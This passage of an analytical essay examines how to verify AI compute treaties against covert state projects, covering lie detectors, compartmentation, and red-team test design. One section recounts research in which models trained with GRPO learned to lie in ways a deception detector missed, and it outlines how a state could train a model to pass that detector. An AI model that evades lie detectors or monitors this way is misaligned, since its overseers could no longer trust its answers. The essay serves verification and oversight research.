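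Inspectors might also find signs of a covert project in the share of people who fail. If 1,000 honest employees took the test, about 160 would fail, and chance would typically move that number by about 12. If 50 of the 1,000 were insiders who lied about a covert project, about 192 would fail. The verifier would then have reason to look more closely at that workplace, even if it couldn't tell which employees had lied. However, the state could easily hide the difference by frightening honest employees at every workplace before the test, so that more of them failed.

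### Eyes, skin and brains

Several newer methods try to measure reactions from a distance or closer to their source. JASON examined eye tracking, thermal cameras that detect changes in skin temperature, and lasers and radar that measure physical signs such as heart rate. It found that most were unproven for detecting deception and none were mature. Sensors and software have improved a great deal in the 18 years since. They can measure heart rate more accurately, but someone still has to show that heart rate reveals lying.

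JASON had a particularly low opinion of voice stress analysis, which looks for signs of lying in the sound of speech. It joked that a cardboard box covered in foil would be far cheaper and might work as well, since people tell the truth more often when they believe a lie detector is working. This effect could help the police with an ordinary suspect, but a state that had tested the device in its own laboratory would tell its staff that it doesn't work.

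Brain scanning also requires a cooperative subject. A person can spoil the image by moving their head, and an inspector may not be able to tell whether the movement was deliberate or caused by discomfort.

An examiner can test for recognition instead of lying. The examiner shows the subject photographs of five control rooms, one of which is in the suspected building, and sees which produces the strongest reaction. Someone who has never been there has a one-in-five chance of reacting most strongly to the right room. If the examiner tests six unrelated details this way, the chance of that person reacting most strongly to the right option every time is about one in 15,600. The verifier must already know six secret details of the site, so the method can confirm a suspicion but can't find a data centre that nobody suspects.

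JASON also warned that cultural differences make intent harder to judge, and that there was no scientific evidence that future behaviour could be detected. A verifier would therefore do better to ask interviewees what they did last year than whether their government plans to cheat.

### The detectors in Plan A

Plan A expects future AI systems to produce much better lie detectors. The AI Futures Project's post on further research lists them as one of two possible "AI Silver Bullet" technologies against covert projects, along with AI auditors that can inspect a site without revealing its secrets. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, quotes the scenario's reasoning that agreements become more stable once lie detection works well on humans, because officials could then prove that they weren't cheating and those who refused a test would need an excuse.

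A search that finds no hidden data centre always leaves some doubt about the places nobody searched, and chip counts and meters can't remove that doubt. Lie detectors could if they worked, because someone has to authorise a project with 500,000 H100e. If the verifier can reliably question everyone with that power, it doesn't need to know where the chips are.

One author of the scenario puts the chance of such lie detectors at about two in three if AI stays for some years at the level of top human experts, and at about 95% with superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's discussion of the scenario, the same author told a reader that the long passage on lie detectors isn't "load-bearing" for the case for Plan A and mainly illustrates how AI could change society. The plan may still work without the detectors, but it would be harder to justify the two governments' confidence by 2040 that no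 covert project exists.

By a rough calculation, if a covert project has a 49% chance of staying hidden for 14 years, lie detectors could lower that chance to about 20%. This assumes a two-in-three chance that the detectors become available before the project finishes, and a 90% chance that they would then expose it. If the project's staff could beat the detectors half the time, the chance of staying hidden would fall only to about 33%.

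In its post on further research, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that lie detectors have downsides, but thinks faster development would be good on balance if it happens openly enough that no single actor or government can capture the technology. A government with the only working detector could demand honesty from others and avoid testing its own officials.

A widely available lie detector could also help a covert project find potential informants. The project might ask its 2,000 insiders every month whether they had contacted a foreign inspector. With a false-alarm rate of 16%, each round would wrongly flag about 320 loyal employees. An inspectorate couldn't accuse 320 innocent people of breaking a treaty, but a secretive state could move them to a guarded compound and continue the project. A mediocre detector might therefore be more useful to the project than to the verifier.

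The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative advances. According to the paper, checks on AI development in data centres should be possible within a few years with serious effort, for example by installing specialised verification hardware and building a data centre that both sides have verified. The verifier would then have less need for lie detectors in declared data centres, but would still have to rule out undeclared ones.

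### Who knows, and how many people to ask

A lie detector compares what people say with what they believe. A programmer who thinks she is improving a weather forecast will pass even a perfect test when she denies working on forbidden AI. Intelligence services and weapons programmes have long relied on compartmentation, the practice of keeping each worker ignorant of the larger purpose.

Suppose $k$ people among $n$ know about the violation, and the verifier questions $m$ of them, chosen at random. With a perfect detector, the chance of finding at least one person who knows is

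$$P = 1-\frac{\binom{n-k}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}} \approx 1-\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^k.$$

This is nearly the same formula as for random replay. For a 95% chance, the verifier needs about $3n/k$ interviews as long as $k$ is fairly large.

| People the verifier can call | People who know | Interviews for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 580 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2,600 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 9,500 |
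| 1 million | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 million | 50 | 58,000 |

The last two rows show how compartmentation raises the number of interviews needed. In a country where a million people might plausibly work on such a project, 1,500 interviews would probably be enough if all 2,000 of the project's workers knew its purpose. If only 50 knew, the verifier would need nearly 40 times as many interviews.

The verifier could still afford to interview 58,000 people. Fifty interviewers, each doing five interviews a day, would need about a year, and even at $1,000 per interview the total would be $58 million. But this assumes a perfect lie detector. With a false-alarm rate of 16%, the programme would wrongly flag about 9,300 people.

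The verifier can also weaken compartmentation by asking workers about facts instead of the project's purpose. The programmer may not know that her project is illegal, but she may know the address where she works and roughly how many servers are there. If that address isn't in the state's declaration, her honest answer exposes the site. The 1,950 workers who don't know the purpose then become useful witnesses, so the verifier again needs about 1,500 interviews instead of 58,000.

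The state's best response is to keep the facts from the people inspectors might interview. Programmers can work through a remote connection without ever learning where the chips are. Technicians can work in a building with a false name and believe that inspectors visit it. These precautions slow the work, since researchers who can't discuss their results will repeat each other's mistakes, but a rich project can tolerate the delay.

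Someone at the top has to know about a covert project, so a verifier with a perfect lie detector might question a few dozen ministers, generals and heads of chip companies rather than the million programmers. A minister could try to stay ignorant by telling subordinates not to report certain things, but the verifier could ask whether the minister had given such an instruction and, if so, question the subordinates.

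Interviews work only if the people who know about the project are on the list, and the state writes the list. It could put the project under an official whose post doesn't appear in any public record, or say that a general who knows about it is ill or abroad. The verifier could build its own list from published papers, conference records, payrolls and travel data, ask each person to name colleagues, and treat unexplained absences as suspicious. But people retire, change jobs and die in every large organisation, and a researcher who stops publishing may just have joined a private company.

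Senior officials also have good reasons to refuse. A defence minister knows where submarines are, and no government would let a foreign inspector question the minister freely with a working lie detector. The two sides could agree in advance on a short list of yes-or-no questions. Twenty answers would reveal at most 20 bits, but a recording of the minister's pulse and voice could reveal much more. The equipment would therefore need the same protections as the replay machines, and both sides would have to trust that it measured accurately and stored nothing else.

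### Choosing and training people who can pass

In most tests of lie detection, ordinary people tell unimportant lies, often a few minutes after receiving their instructions. A covert project's employees may have months to practise, may believe that lying is their patriotic duty, and may fear their own government far more than the inspector. A detector that relies on fear of exposure may therefore miss their lies. It may also flag honest employees of the same government, who may be afraid even when telling the truth because one wrong word could end their careers.

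A state could further improve its chances by hiring only people who can beat lie detection. Suppose a detector catches 80% of liars, and the same 20% beat it every time. A project that needs 2,000 insiders could have 10,000 candidates lie in practice tests and hire those who pass. Repeating the tests would separate ability from luck, since someone with a 20% chance of passing each time would pass five in a row only about once in 3,100 attempts. At $500 a test, testing every candidate five times would cost $25 million.

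If the same people can beat a lie detector repeatedly, a covert project could use rehearsals to find them and staff itself with them. The 80% detection rate measured on the general population would then be almost no guide to how many of the project's staff get caught, and the verifier could run twice as many interviews and still catch hardly anyone. If each missed lie is instead a matter of chance, rehearsal gains the project nothing, and a second interview would catch most of the people who passed the first. Developers of lie detectors therefore need to measure whether the same people beat them repeatedly, as well as how many people do.

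A covert project that selects staff for their ability to lie also loses talent that money can't easily replace. A country may have thousands of suitable technicians but only a few dozen researchers who can lead a frontier AI project. If the state rejects four out of five of those researchers because they lie badly, it loses most of the project's potential leaders. It could instead keep the bad liars away from inspectors, but then it would have to explain the absence of some of the country's best-known researchers.

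The verifier could respond by changing the detector between the state's rehearsals and the real interviews. It would need a method the state hadn't copied and enough evidence to convince other governments that this secret method works. Those aims conflict because independent scientists can't check a device they aren't allowed to see. Developing the detector in the open, as Plan A proposes, would make it easier to trust but also easier to practise against.

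### When AI agents replace the insiders

Every check on people becomes weaker as AI agents do more of the research. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, argues that needing other people restrains dictators, and that a loyal AI workforce could remove this restraint. The same need restrains a covert project, because any human researcher it hires could reveal it.

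If AI agents reduced the number of insiders from 2,000 to 100, and each insider still had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would fall from about 86% to less than 10%. In a pool of a million people, the verifier would also need about 30,000 random interviews instead of 1,500 to have the same chance of reaching an insider. The main drawback for the project would be that the agents use some of its computing capacity, but it wouldn't have to pay, watch or house the other 1,900 people.

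Some human jobs would be harder to eliminate. Electricians have to connect the power supply, drivers deliver the servers, and technicians replace broken parts, at least until robots can do this work. These workers know less about the research but more about the buildings. As the research staff shrinks, interviewers would do better to spend more time interviewing contractors and utility workers.

The remaining human sources would also be more valuable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that human sources will become more important as AI makes technical intelligence cheap, floods the world with false information and possibly weakens the security of electronic communications. But it also predicts that counterintelligence services will use AI to anticipate where foreign officers will operate. An informer inside a covert project might then have more to offer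 but find it more dangerous to meet anyone.

### Questioning the AI models

The AI agents that replace human insiders might serve as witnesses. Inspectors could ask an agent in a declared data centre whether it had prepared training data for an undeclared cluster. Most models don't remember earlier sessions unless their operator stores a record, so inspectors would need those records too. They would also need a way to tell whether the agent was lying.

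AI models are in some ways much better subjects for lie detection research than people. Researchers can copy a model, ask it the same question a thousand times and read the numbers inside it while it answers. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* describes a contest for lie detectors in which the organisers estimated what a model believed by questioning it repeatedly when it had no pressure to lie. They took its consistent answer as its belief and could then label any statement that contradicted it as a lie. Interviewers can't get such a baseline from a general who has been under pressure for years.

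The contest had two tracks. In the "black-box" track, a detector could read the conversation and question the model. In the "white-box" track, it could also use the model's internal activity, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. A verifier that wanted white-box access would have to put its detector inside the prover's secure room, because that access could expose the model's weights.

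A prover can train its model against the detector. Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied the effects of such training in *Avoiding AI Deception*, although they were interested in developers who want honest models. They made 65,000 artificial conversations, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicted the facts supplied. They trained lie detectors on 5% of the answer pairs and then trained several Llama 3 models on simulated human ratings. The simulated raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, but preferred the truth to a detected lie 88% of the time.

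How often the trained models lied depended heavily on the share of lies the detector caught. When it caught more than 80%, the models lied in less than 25% of their answers. When it caught 60-70%, models trained with a method called GRPO lied more than 85% of the time, and nearly all their lies escaped detection if the detector kept the same sensitivity.

The second result is worse than the raters' preferences alone would suggest. If those preferences are converted into rewards with the usual formula, an undetected lie earns about 1.0 more than the truth and a detected one about 2.0 less. For a detection rate $t$, the average gain from lying is then

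$$(1-t)\times 1.0 - t\times 2.0 = 1-3t.$$

A model that couldn't predict which lies the detector would miss should stop lying once the detector caught about a third of them. The GRPO models kept lying even when it caught twice that share, because they had learned which lies it would miss.

The training method mattered too. In GRPO, a model writes its own answers and learns from their scores, so it can try many different lies. Another method, DPO, trains a model on pairs of existing answers. Models trained with DPO lied about half as often on average, and never in more than 65% of answers. Penalising a model for moving too far from its original, honest version also helped. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a stronger penalty reduced GRPO's deception rate from as much as 95% to as little as 25%.

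Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, DPO or a similar method, and a substantial penalty. A state that wanted a deceptive model would instead choose GRPO, remove the penalty and keep training until the model passed the state's copy of the detector. Their experiments used artificial conversations and simulated raters, so the thresholds may not apply to a frontier model hiding a military project. But the evasion they found was unintended, and a prover that tried to produce it would probably do better.

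Follow-up work hasn't settled whether detectors can withstand this. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, reports early signs that white-box detectors hold up under adversarial pressure. A month later, *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) described research on their robustness as sparse. About 25 researchers at the workshop drew up principles for judging detectors, and several groups thought that making detectors robust to models trained against them was too large a problem to expect every new study to address. Studies meant for a verifier facing a state need to address that problem first.

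Lie detectors also need to be tested on realistic lies. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that researchers can't properly test a detector without clear examples of both honest models and models that deceive strategically. Conversations in which a model is told to lie are easy to produce, but participants at the FAR.AI workshop considered simple versions too easy to be informative. They preferred a contest in which one team trains a model to do a secret task without triggering a monitor run by a second team, which can also interrogate the model. To represent a state, the first team would also need a copy of the monitor and as many attempts as its budget allowed.

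## How to run a test in which the covert side has the larger budget

In 1967 the United States had military officers act as foreign inspectors at four of its own nuclear weapons plants while the plants' staff tried to fool them. That exercise and a few later ones show how to set up a similar test for AI compute verification, but none of them measured what happens when the cheating side has more money than the inspectors.

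### Fake bombs and doctored samples

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*, the exercise, Field Test FT-34, was part of a programme that the Defense Department and the US arms control agency set up in 1963 to test whether disarmament measures were technically feasible. The United States had offered to move 60,000 kg of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000 kg. Each side would get the uranium by dismantling nuclear weapons under inspection. The inspectors would want proof that the weapons were real, but the host would want to keep its designs secret.

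*Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) is the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's final report on a test in which the organisers mixed 40 real weapons with 32 fakes. Teams of two or four inspectors examined them at four levels of access.

| What inspectors could use | Fakes identified | Real weapons wrongly called fake | Classified items exposed in the whole exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
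| Outside view, weight and dimensions | 3% | 15% | 34 |
| The above, plus Geiger counters and open access doors | 40% | 10% | 41 |
| The above, plus neutron and gamma-ray detectors | 53% | 8% | 60 |
| The above, plus X-ray plates | 62% | 5% | 112 |

Overall, the inspectors got 478 of 720 judgements right, or 66%. At the lowest level of access they were right about 49% of the time, less than the 56% they would have scored by calling every weapon real. X-rays nearly doubled the number of secrets exposed but raised the share of fakes identified by only nine percentage points.

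These percentages depend heavily on the fakes. The organisers built four types. They expected inspectors to spot three of them, each at a higher level of access than the last, and to miss the fourth, a converted training warhead from the Hawk missile, every time. A state that wanted to cheat would use only the fourth type, so the 62% is a poor guide to how often inspectors would catch it.

The second half of the exercise took place in the plants' laboratories, where inspectors checked the purity of the uranium and plutonium. Laboratory staff tampered with 187 of 504 sample operations, for example by swapping a chemical or by remotely heating a filament that carried a different sample. The inspectors caught seven of the 187, mostly because equipment failed or someone made a mistake. In one case a technician remarked in front of them that a colleague had changed part of an instrument the night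 before. Staff later tried 12 of the 187 on three professional scientists, who caught none.

Specialists concluded afterwards that a host using its own laboratory could overstate the uranium-235 in a sample by about 5%. On a transfer of 60,000 kg, this would hide a shortfall of nearly 2,900 kg, more than 100 times the amount that the IAEA considers roughly enough for a first bomb. The agency recommended that inspectors have complete control of the laboratory.

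FT-34 took about 43 person-years. The agency didn't split this total between cheating and checking, so nobody can calculate how the results would have changed if the cheating side had had a larger budget. The agency also called the tricks it used to cheat relatively unsophisticated.

### Breaking seals for a few dollars

Inspectors often seal containers or equipment so that they can see later whether anyone has opened them. A team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent years attacking these seals. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* reports that the team defeated all 79 designs it examined with quick, low-tech methods. Some of those seals were in use or under consideration for nuclear security. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, assessed another 198. In a later summary, the laboratory reported that its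 team had found quick and easy ways to defeat all of the hundreds of seals it had studied, including high-tech electronic ones.

Across 244 seal designs, the median attack took one person 43 seconds and $5 worth of tools and supplies. Expensive seals took hardly any longer to defeat than cheap ones. A verifier facing a rich state would therefore learn little about how well its equipment resists attack from the equipment's price.

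But the researchers who tested the 79 seals also thought that minor, inexpensive changes would greatly improve many of them. If they were right, the verifier could respond to a $5 attack at little cost. The test therefore needs to continue after the first successful attack so that the verifier can respond.

### Alternating rounds and a testbed with 16 chips

Wasil and colleagues suggest such an exchange for AI agreements. A red team, playing the cheater, proposes a way to hide a data centre or a training run. A blue team, playing the verifier, looks for a method that would catch it, and the red team tries again. For example, the red team might put the data centre inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use. The blue team could respond by tracking chip deliveries, and the red team might then switch to older or domestically made chips.

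This is a proposal for future research, so it has no results. It would have the researchers brainstorm both sides' moves themselves. That would be a cheap way to find gaps in a verification scheme, but it wouldn't show whether any of the ideas work.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to attack working equipment. Lucid is fitting verification devices to two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute that runs real workloads. The devices are meant to confirm where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model is loaded. The institute controls the attacks and writes the test plan, which Lucid doesn't see in advance. The two agree before testing begins on rules for publishing the results, including negative ones.

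The planned attacks include forging the chips' identity reports, falsifying power readings, hiding network traffic and physically tampering with the servers. Lucid has given itself 18 months to meet its targets, which include estimating computation from power use to within 10%, detecting chips that are moved without permission, and fixing every serious software vulnerability the testers find.

Lucid acknowledges that sixteen chips are far fewer than a frontier cluster has, and that nobody knows how to extend the system to 100,000. The system can't check undeclared chips, and it can limit and measure side channels but not eliminate them. Lucid says it isn't good enough for a treaty. The announcement gives no target for false alarms and no budget for the attackers. Without a stated budget, a successful defence could just mean that the attackers ran out of time or money.

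### Choosing the violation and the budgets

The organisers should first decide which violation matters. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants used in FT-34, doubted the test's value partly for this reason. In the commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), they recalled that the US government had already decided it didn't matter whether the dismantled weapons were real, as long as each side handed over the agreed uranium. On that view, the 720 judgements about fakes were irrelevant to whether a side had complied with the agreement.

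For AI, the rule might forbid any undeclared training run above $10^{26}$ operations. About 8,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could finish such a run in a year. The violation to test is then a hidden run of that size, on declared chips, undeclared chips or both. Lucid permits a 10% error, which on a declared cluster of 100,000 H100s would be larger than the whole run.

The red team should have three budgets to use against the same verifier: one equal to the verifier's, one three times as large and one ten times as large. This money is for evasion only. The organisers supply the chips that the forbidden run would need without any disguise, and charge the red team for any extra chips or running time that the disguise requires.

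Three budgets can reveal a difference that a single contest would miss. Suppose two checks give the following results:

| Red team's evasion budget | Runs caught by check A | Runs caught by check B |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 80% | 80% |
| $30 million | 78% | 55% |
| $100 million | 75% | 20% |

With equal budgets the checks look equally good, but against a rich state only check A is worth having.

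The red team should also know the full scheme, so it should get the designs, the software, any trained classifiers and copies of the equipment to practise on. The verifier may hide only what it can easily change, such as its random numbers and the times of its measurements.

Preparation is harder to reproduce because a state might rehearse for years. The organisers could freeze the verifier's design and give the red team a year to prepare against it. They could also start the exercise with some of the preparation already done, such as hidden transmitters placed inside the servers.

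After the first round, the verifier should get extra money and a few months to respond, and then the red team should attack again. The most useful result is how much the verifier must spend to offset each dollar the red team spends on evasion. If the red team spent an additional $20 million to cut check B's detection rate from 80% to 55%, and the verifier restored it for $4 million, the verifier spent 20 cents per dollar of evasion.

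### Honest runs and the number of trials

Most of the trials should contain no violation, and the verifier shouldn't know how many contain one. In FT-34, 44% of the weapons were fakes and staff tampered with 37% of the laboratory operations. Real violations would be much rarer. Inspectors who expect to find cheating every day will probably report it more readily than inspectors who have seen nothing suspicious for years.

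The instructions given to inspectors also affect the results. FT-34's inspectors had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason to call it fake, which should have reduced false alarms and let more fakes through. They still called 9% of the real weapons fake, and the agency attributed some of these errors to guessing. An AI test should include honest operators with odd habits, old chips and poorly kept records, because a real verifier will encounter them.

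Organisers often have too few trials to support strong claims. If the verifier catches 10 out of 10 violations, the organisers can be 95% confident only that its true detection rate is above 74%. If it catches 30 out of 30, that figure rises to 90%. Showing with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 honest runs without a false alarm.

These calculations also assume that the trials are independent. FT-34's 187 laboratory evasions used fewer than a dozen techniques, so they were much weaker evidence than 187 separately invented attacks would have been. Organisers of an AI test should count how many different methods the red team tried as well as how many runs it hid.

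### Scoring time, computing and cost

The simplest score is the share of violations that the verifier catches, but it leaves out timing. Daley points out that a regime that detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. The test should therefore also measure how long the verifier takes to gather enough evidence for its government to act on, rather than stopping at the first suspicious reading.

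Suppose the red team attempts one-year runs. Verifier A catches 90% of them, but only after ten months. Verifier B catches 60%, after two months. With A, the red team completes 10% of its runs and on average does 85% of the computing it planned. With B, it completes 40% of its runs but on average does only half of the planned computing.

Which verifier is better depends on what an unfinished run is worth. If the model is useless until the last month and the government can reliably stop the work, A is better. If the red team can save its progress and continue at another site, or if a partly trained model is already dangerous, B may be better. The organisers should therefore publish the whole distribution of detection times and how much computing the red team completed before each detection.

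They should also record what each side gave up, including staff time, wasted chips and lost speed. For an honest prover, they should count lost secrets too. FT-34 measured this well, because classification specialists watched every operation and counted what it exposed. In an AI test, observers could try to reconstruct an honest company's research plans from the data that the verifier collects. Daley recommends testing for such leaks when queries are repeated and when the answers are combined with other data, since answers that are harmless alone may together reveal something valuable.

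### Tabletop, laboratory and field tests

A tabletop exercise can cover a whole country and any budget, because the players only have to describe what they would buy. It is good at finding gaps between checks, such as a site that neither the chip auditors nor the intelligence services think they are responsible for. It can't measure how often a disguise works.

FT-34 included a rare comparison of judgments made on paper with inspections in the field. After the inspections, five teams of specialists from weapons laboratories judged the same weapons and fakes from written information. They were right 67% of the time, almost the same as the field inspectors. But with neutron and gamma-ray data, the specialists identified only 23% of the fakes, while the inspectors identified 53%. The specialists also made far fewer false accusations. A tabletop exercise could likewise get the overall score about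 right but be badly wrong about particular checks.

A laboratory test suits a single device or method, because the red team can attack it hundreds of times. Most of the results in earlier sections on power readings, memory wipes and replay came from laboratory tests. These tests show whether a trick works on the real equipment, but not whether a thousand employees could keep using it for a year without a mistake.

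Field tests reveal those mistakes. In FT-34, they accounted for most of the inspectors' few successes in the laboratories. The test also showed that the inspectors' record of the weight going in and out was off by as much as 800 pounds for one batch of weapons, or about 93% of the weight of all the nuclear material recovered from a batch. To the host's surprise, inspectors worked out the dimensions of secret parts from empty containers that the plants treated as unclassified.

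The organisers and the Commission's staff disagreed about how much they had learned from the trial. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that planners can't anticipate every problem and recommended another full trial before any foreign inspection. The Atomic Energy Commission staff had expected few surprises and saw no reason to change their minds. But even if they already knew that a trick was possible, only a trial could show that it worked 180 times out of 187.

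### Spending that no exercise can afford

No organiser will pay for a secret chip factory or a national espionage campaign. Scaling both budgets down doesn't solve this, because some purchases have a minimum price. If a compromised chip design costs $1 billion, a red team with $100 million can't buy one. The detection rate might fall only slightly as the red team's budget grows from $10 million to $100 million, then collapse at $1 billion, so a linear extrapolation from the smaller budgets to a state's budget would be unreliable.

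It is better to simulate the larger budget by giving the red team something that money could buy. In one round the organisers could give it the secret key stored in the verifier's power meters. In another they could give it a corrupt inspector, or a chip that does twice as much work per watt as the verifier believes possible. Separate experts would estimate what each of these would cost a state and how likely an attempt to obtain it would be to fail or leak. The organisers would then publish the detection rate with and without each advantage, next to the range of cost estimates.

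This separates the question of whether a state could get the key from the question of how much harm the key would do, which people often argue about together. Readers who disagree with the price estimate can substitute their own without repeating the experiment. The method can't cover purchases that the testers haven't thought of, and a state with thousands of engineers may well think of some.

### When one purchase defeats several checks

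These purchases matter most when they cause a common-mode failure. Suppose a verifier has five independent checks and each has a 30% chance of catching a violation. The chance that at least one catches it is

$$1-(1-0.3)^5 = 83\%.$$

If one purchase disables three of the checks, two remain and the chance of detection falls to $1-0.7^2 = 51\%$. The covert side might buy a shared supplier or a flaw in software that all three checks use, or bribe an official who oversees the people running them.

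Adding checks doesn't necessarily help. A sixth check should raise the original figure from 83% to 88%. After the purchase, it raises the figure from 51% to 66% if it is independent, but leaves it at 51% if it depends on the same supplier as the disabled checks. To get back to 83%, the verifier needs three new checks that the purchase doesn't affect.

To find this weakness, organisers have to run the checks together on the same violations. Testing each check separately and combining the results would miss it. Suppose two checks each catch 30 of 100 violations. If the checks are independent, both should catch about nine of the same violations, for a total of about 51 caught. If both catch 25 of the same violations, the total is only 35, and the second check adds just five.

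Before the test, the verifier should list the suppliers, software, staff and secrets that each check depends on. The red team can use the list to choose its purchases, and the verifier can use it to decide what to replace first. Buying a meter from a second country may help the verifier more than making the first meter twice as accurate.

### How to spread the effort

The verifier also has to decide how to divide its money between detecting different kinds of cheating. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources chooses where to look and a violator, who knows the inspector's strategy, chooses where to cheat. The inspector does best by making its exact choices unpredictable and leaving no kind of cheating much safer than the others.

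In a simple version, the chance of detection on each route rises in proportion to what the verifier spends there. If a million dollars buys $a_i$ percentage points of detection on route $i$, a verifier with $B$ million dollars should spend until all routes have the same detection probability:

$$p = \frac{B}{\sum_i 1/a_i}.$$

Suppose the verifier has $10 million a year. Each million raises the chance of detecting cheating by 10 percentage points at declared data centres but by only 2.5 points at hidden ones. If the verifier splits the money evenly, it catches 50% of cheating at declared sites and 12.5% at hidden ones, so the cheater builds a hidden site. If it spends $2 million on declared sites and $8 million on hidden ones, it catches 20% at both. The verifier should therefore spend most of its budget where each dollar detects the least cheating. An agency judged by its number of successful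 inspections would be reluctant to do this.

Now suppose the covert project spends $30 million on better camouflage, so that each million the verifier spends on finding hidden sites adds only one percentage point of detection. If the verifier's spending doesn't change, detection of hidden sites falls to 8%. Redividing the same $10 million as well as possible raises it only to 9%. To restore 20% on both routes, the verifier needs $22 million. The extra $12 million is 40 cents for every dollar the covert project spent on camouflage.

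Real routes don't give such steady returns, and some offer the cheater more than others. A route that could yield only a small model deserves less attention than one that could yield a frontier model. The calculation also assumes that the verifier knows how effective its spending is, which it could learn only from tests like the ones described here.

### Ratings against a state

Until such tests exist, governments have to rely largely on expert ratings. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use. Companies already sell or use the basic technology for 15 of them. Ansari then assesses them against three levels of capability and four kinds of adversary: a model's developer, its operator (a company or state), its users, and anyone who modifies it. None of the 20 is adequate against an operator with the capabilities of a state.

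Many of these tools were built for companies that want to control their customers, and a state that runs its own data centre can change or remove the software. The finding therefore applies less to equipment that the verifier owns and guards. It is also a judgement, not a measured detection rate. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven of the 20 mechanisms and agreed exactly on five, but did not rate how well they would resist a state.

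An earlier companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), finds a similar problem with 20 hardware-based mechanisms. The ones a treaty would need most, such as meters inside the chips and cryptographic proofs of training, are the least developed. Ansari cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and widespread deployment another four years.

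Ansari argues that hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof against a state, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. This goal is more realistic, but the Los Alamos seals had the same purpose, and the team defeated all of them. Governments shouldn't accept a claim of tamper evidence until a well-funded red team has tried to open the device and close it again unnoticed.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

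A test can estimate that a covert project with three times the verifier's budget has a 25% chance of finishing its run. Whether a government should sign an agreement on those terms also depends on what the hidden model could do, how quickly the other side could respond, and what would happen without an agreement.

In the 1963 test-ban talks, one government proposed three inspections a year and the other proposed seven. To see how much the extra four might have helped, suppose that seismologists recorded 100 ambiguous tremors in a year and one was a nuclear test. Three random inspections would have a 3% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7% chance. If other evidence had narrowed the list to ten tremors, the chances would be 30% and 70%. Political leaders still had to decide whether the higher chance of detection justified admitting more foreign inspectors.

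The talks also show how people can use a possible evasion to block an agreement. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, explains that opponents of a ban assumed conditions that made this easy and argued that any remaining chance of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to build the cavity and hide the other signs. Muffling was physically possible, but that didn't determine how much risk of cheating a government should accept.

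A red team with ten times the verifier's budget will almost certainly find a weakness, and opponents of an AI agreement could use its best attack in the same way. Governments can limit this by choosing a pass mark before the test, which would also make it harder for supporters to lower the standard after a bad result. For example, governments might require an 80% chance of stopping a $10^{26}$-operation run before it is half finished, against a red team with three times the verifier's budget, and no more than one false accusation in ten years. The results at ten times the budget would then show how quickly the protection weakens as the red team's budget grows.

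Two rival governments may still choose different pass marks, but joint tests would at least let them argue from the same measurements. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Each side would probably withhold its best attacks, so a joint test is likely to underestimate what a state can do.

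### Publishing without training evaders

A detailed account of successful attacks could help future cheaters. But if other governments can't see the evidence, they have little reason to trust the verifier's claims. Daley suggests that a panel with security clearances, or one that both sides trust, could keep the methods secret while publishing its conclusions and the uncertainty around them. He also wants the organisers to agree in advance on what the attacker can do, disclose who paid for the work, and have an independent group repeat it.

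The harm from publishing an attack depends partly on the opponent. A state that already has the verifier's equipment and years to practise may learn little, but a company or a poorer state could save a lot of time. The harm also depends on how quickly the verifier can fix the problem. If the attack exploits a software error, the organisers can wait a few weeks for the repair and then publish, but publishing an attack on a part inside a million installed chips could leave the verifier exposed for years.

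In the second case, the organisers could publish the detection rate, the red team's budget and the number of checks that failed, but keep the method secret until the verifier has replaced the part or added another check. They should also set a date for reviewing that decision, because otherwise an agency could keep a failed test secret indefinitely to protect its reputation.
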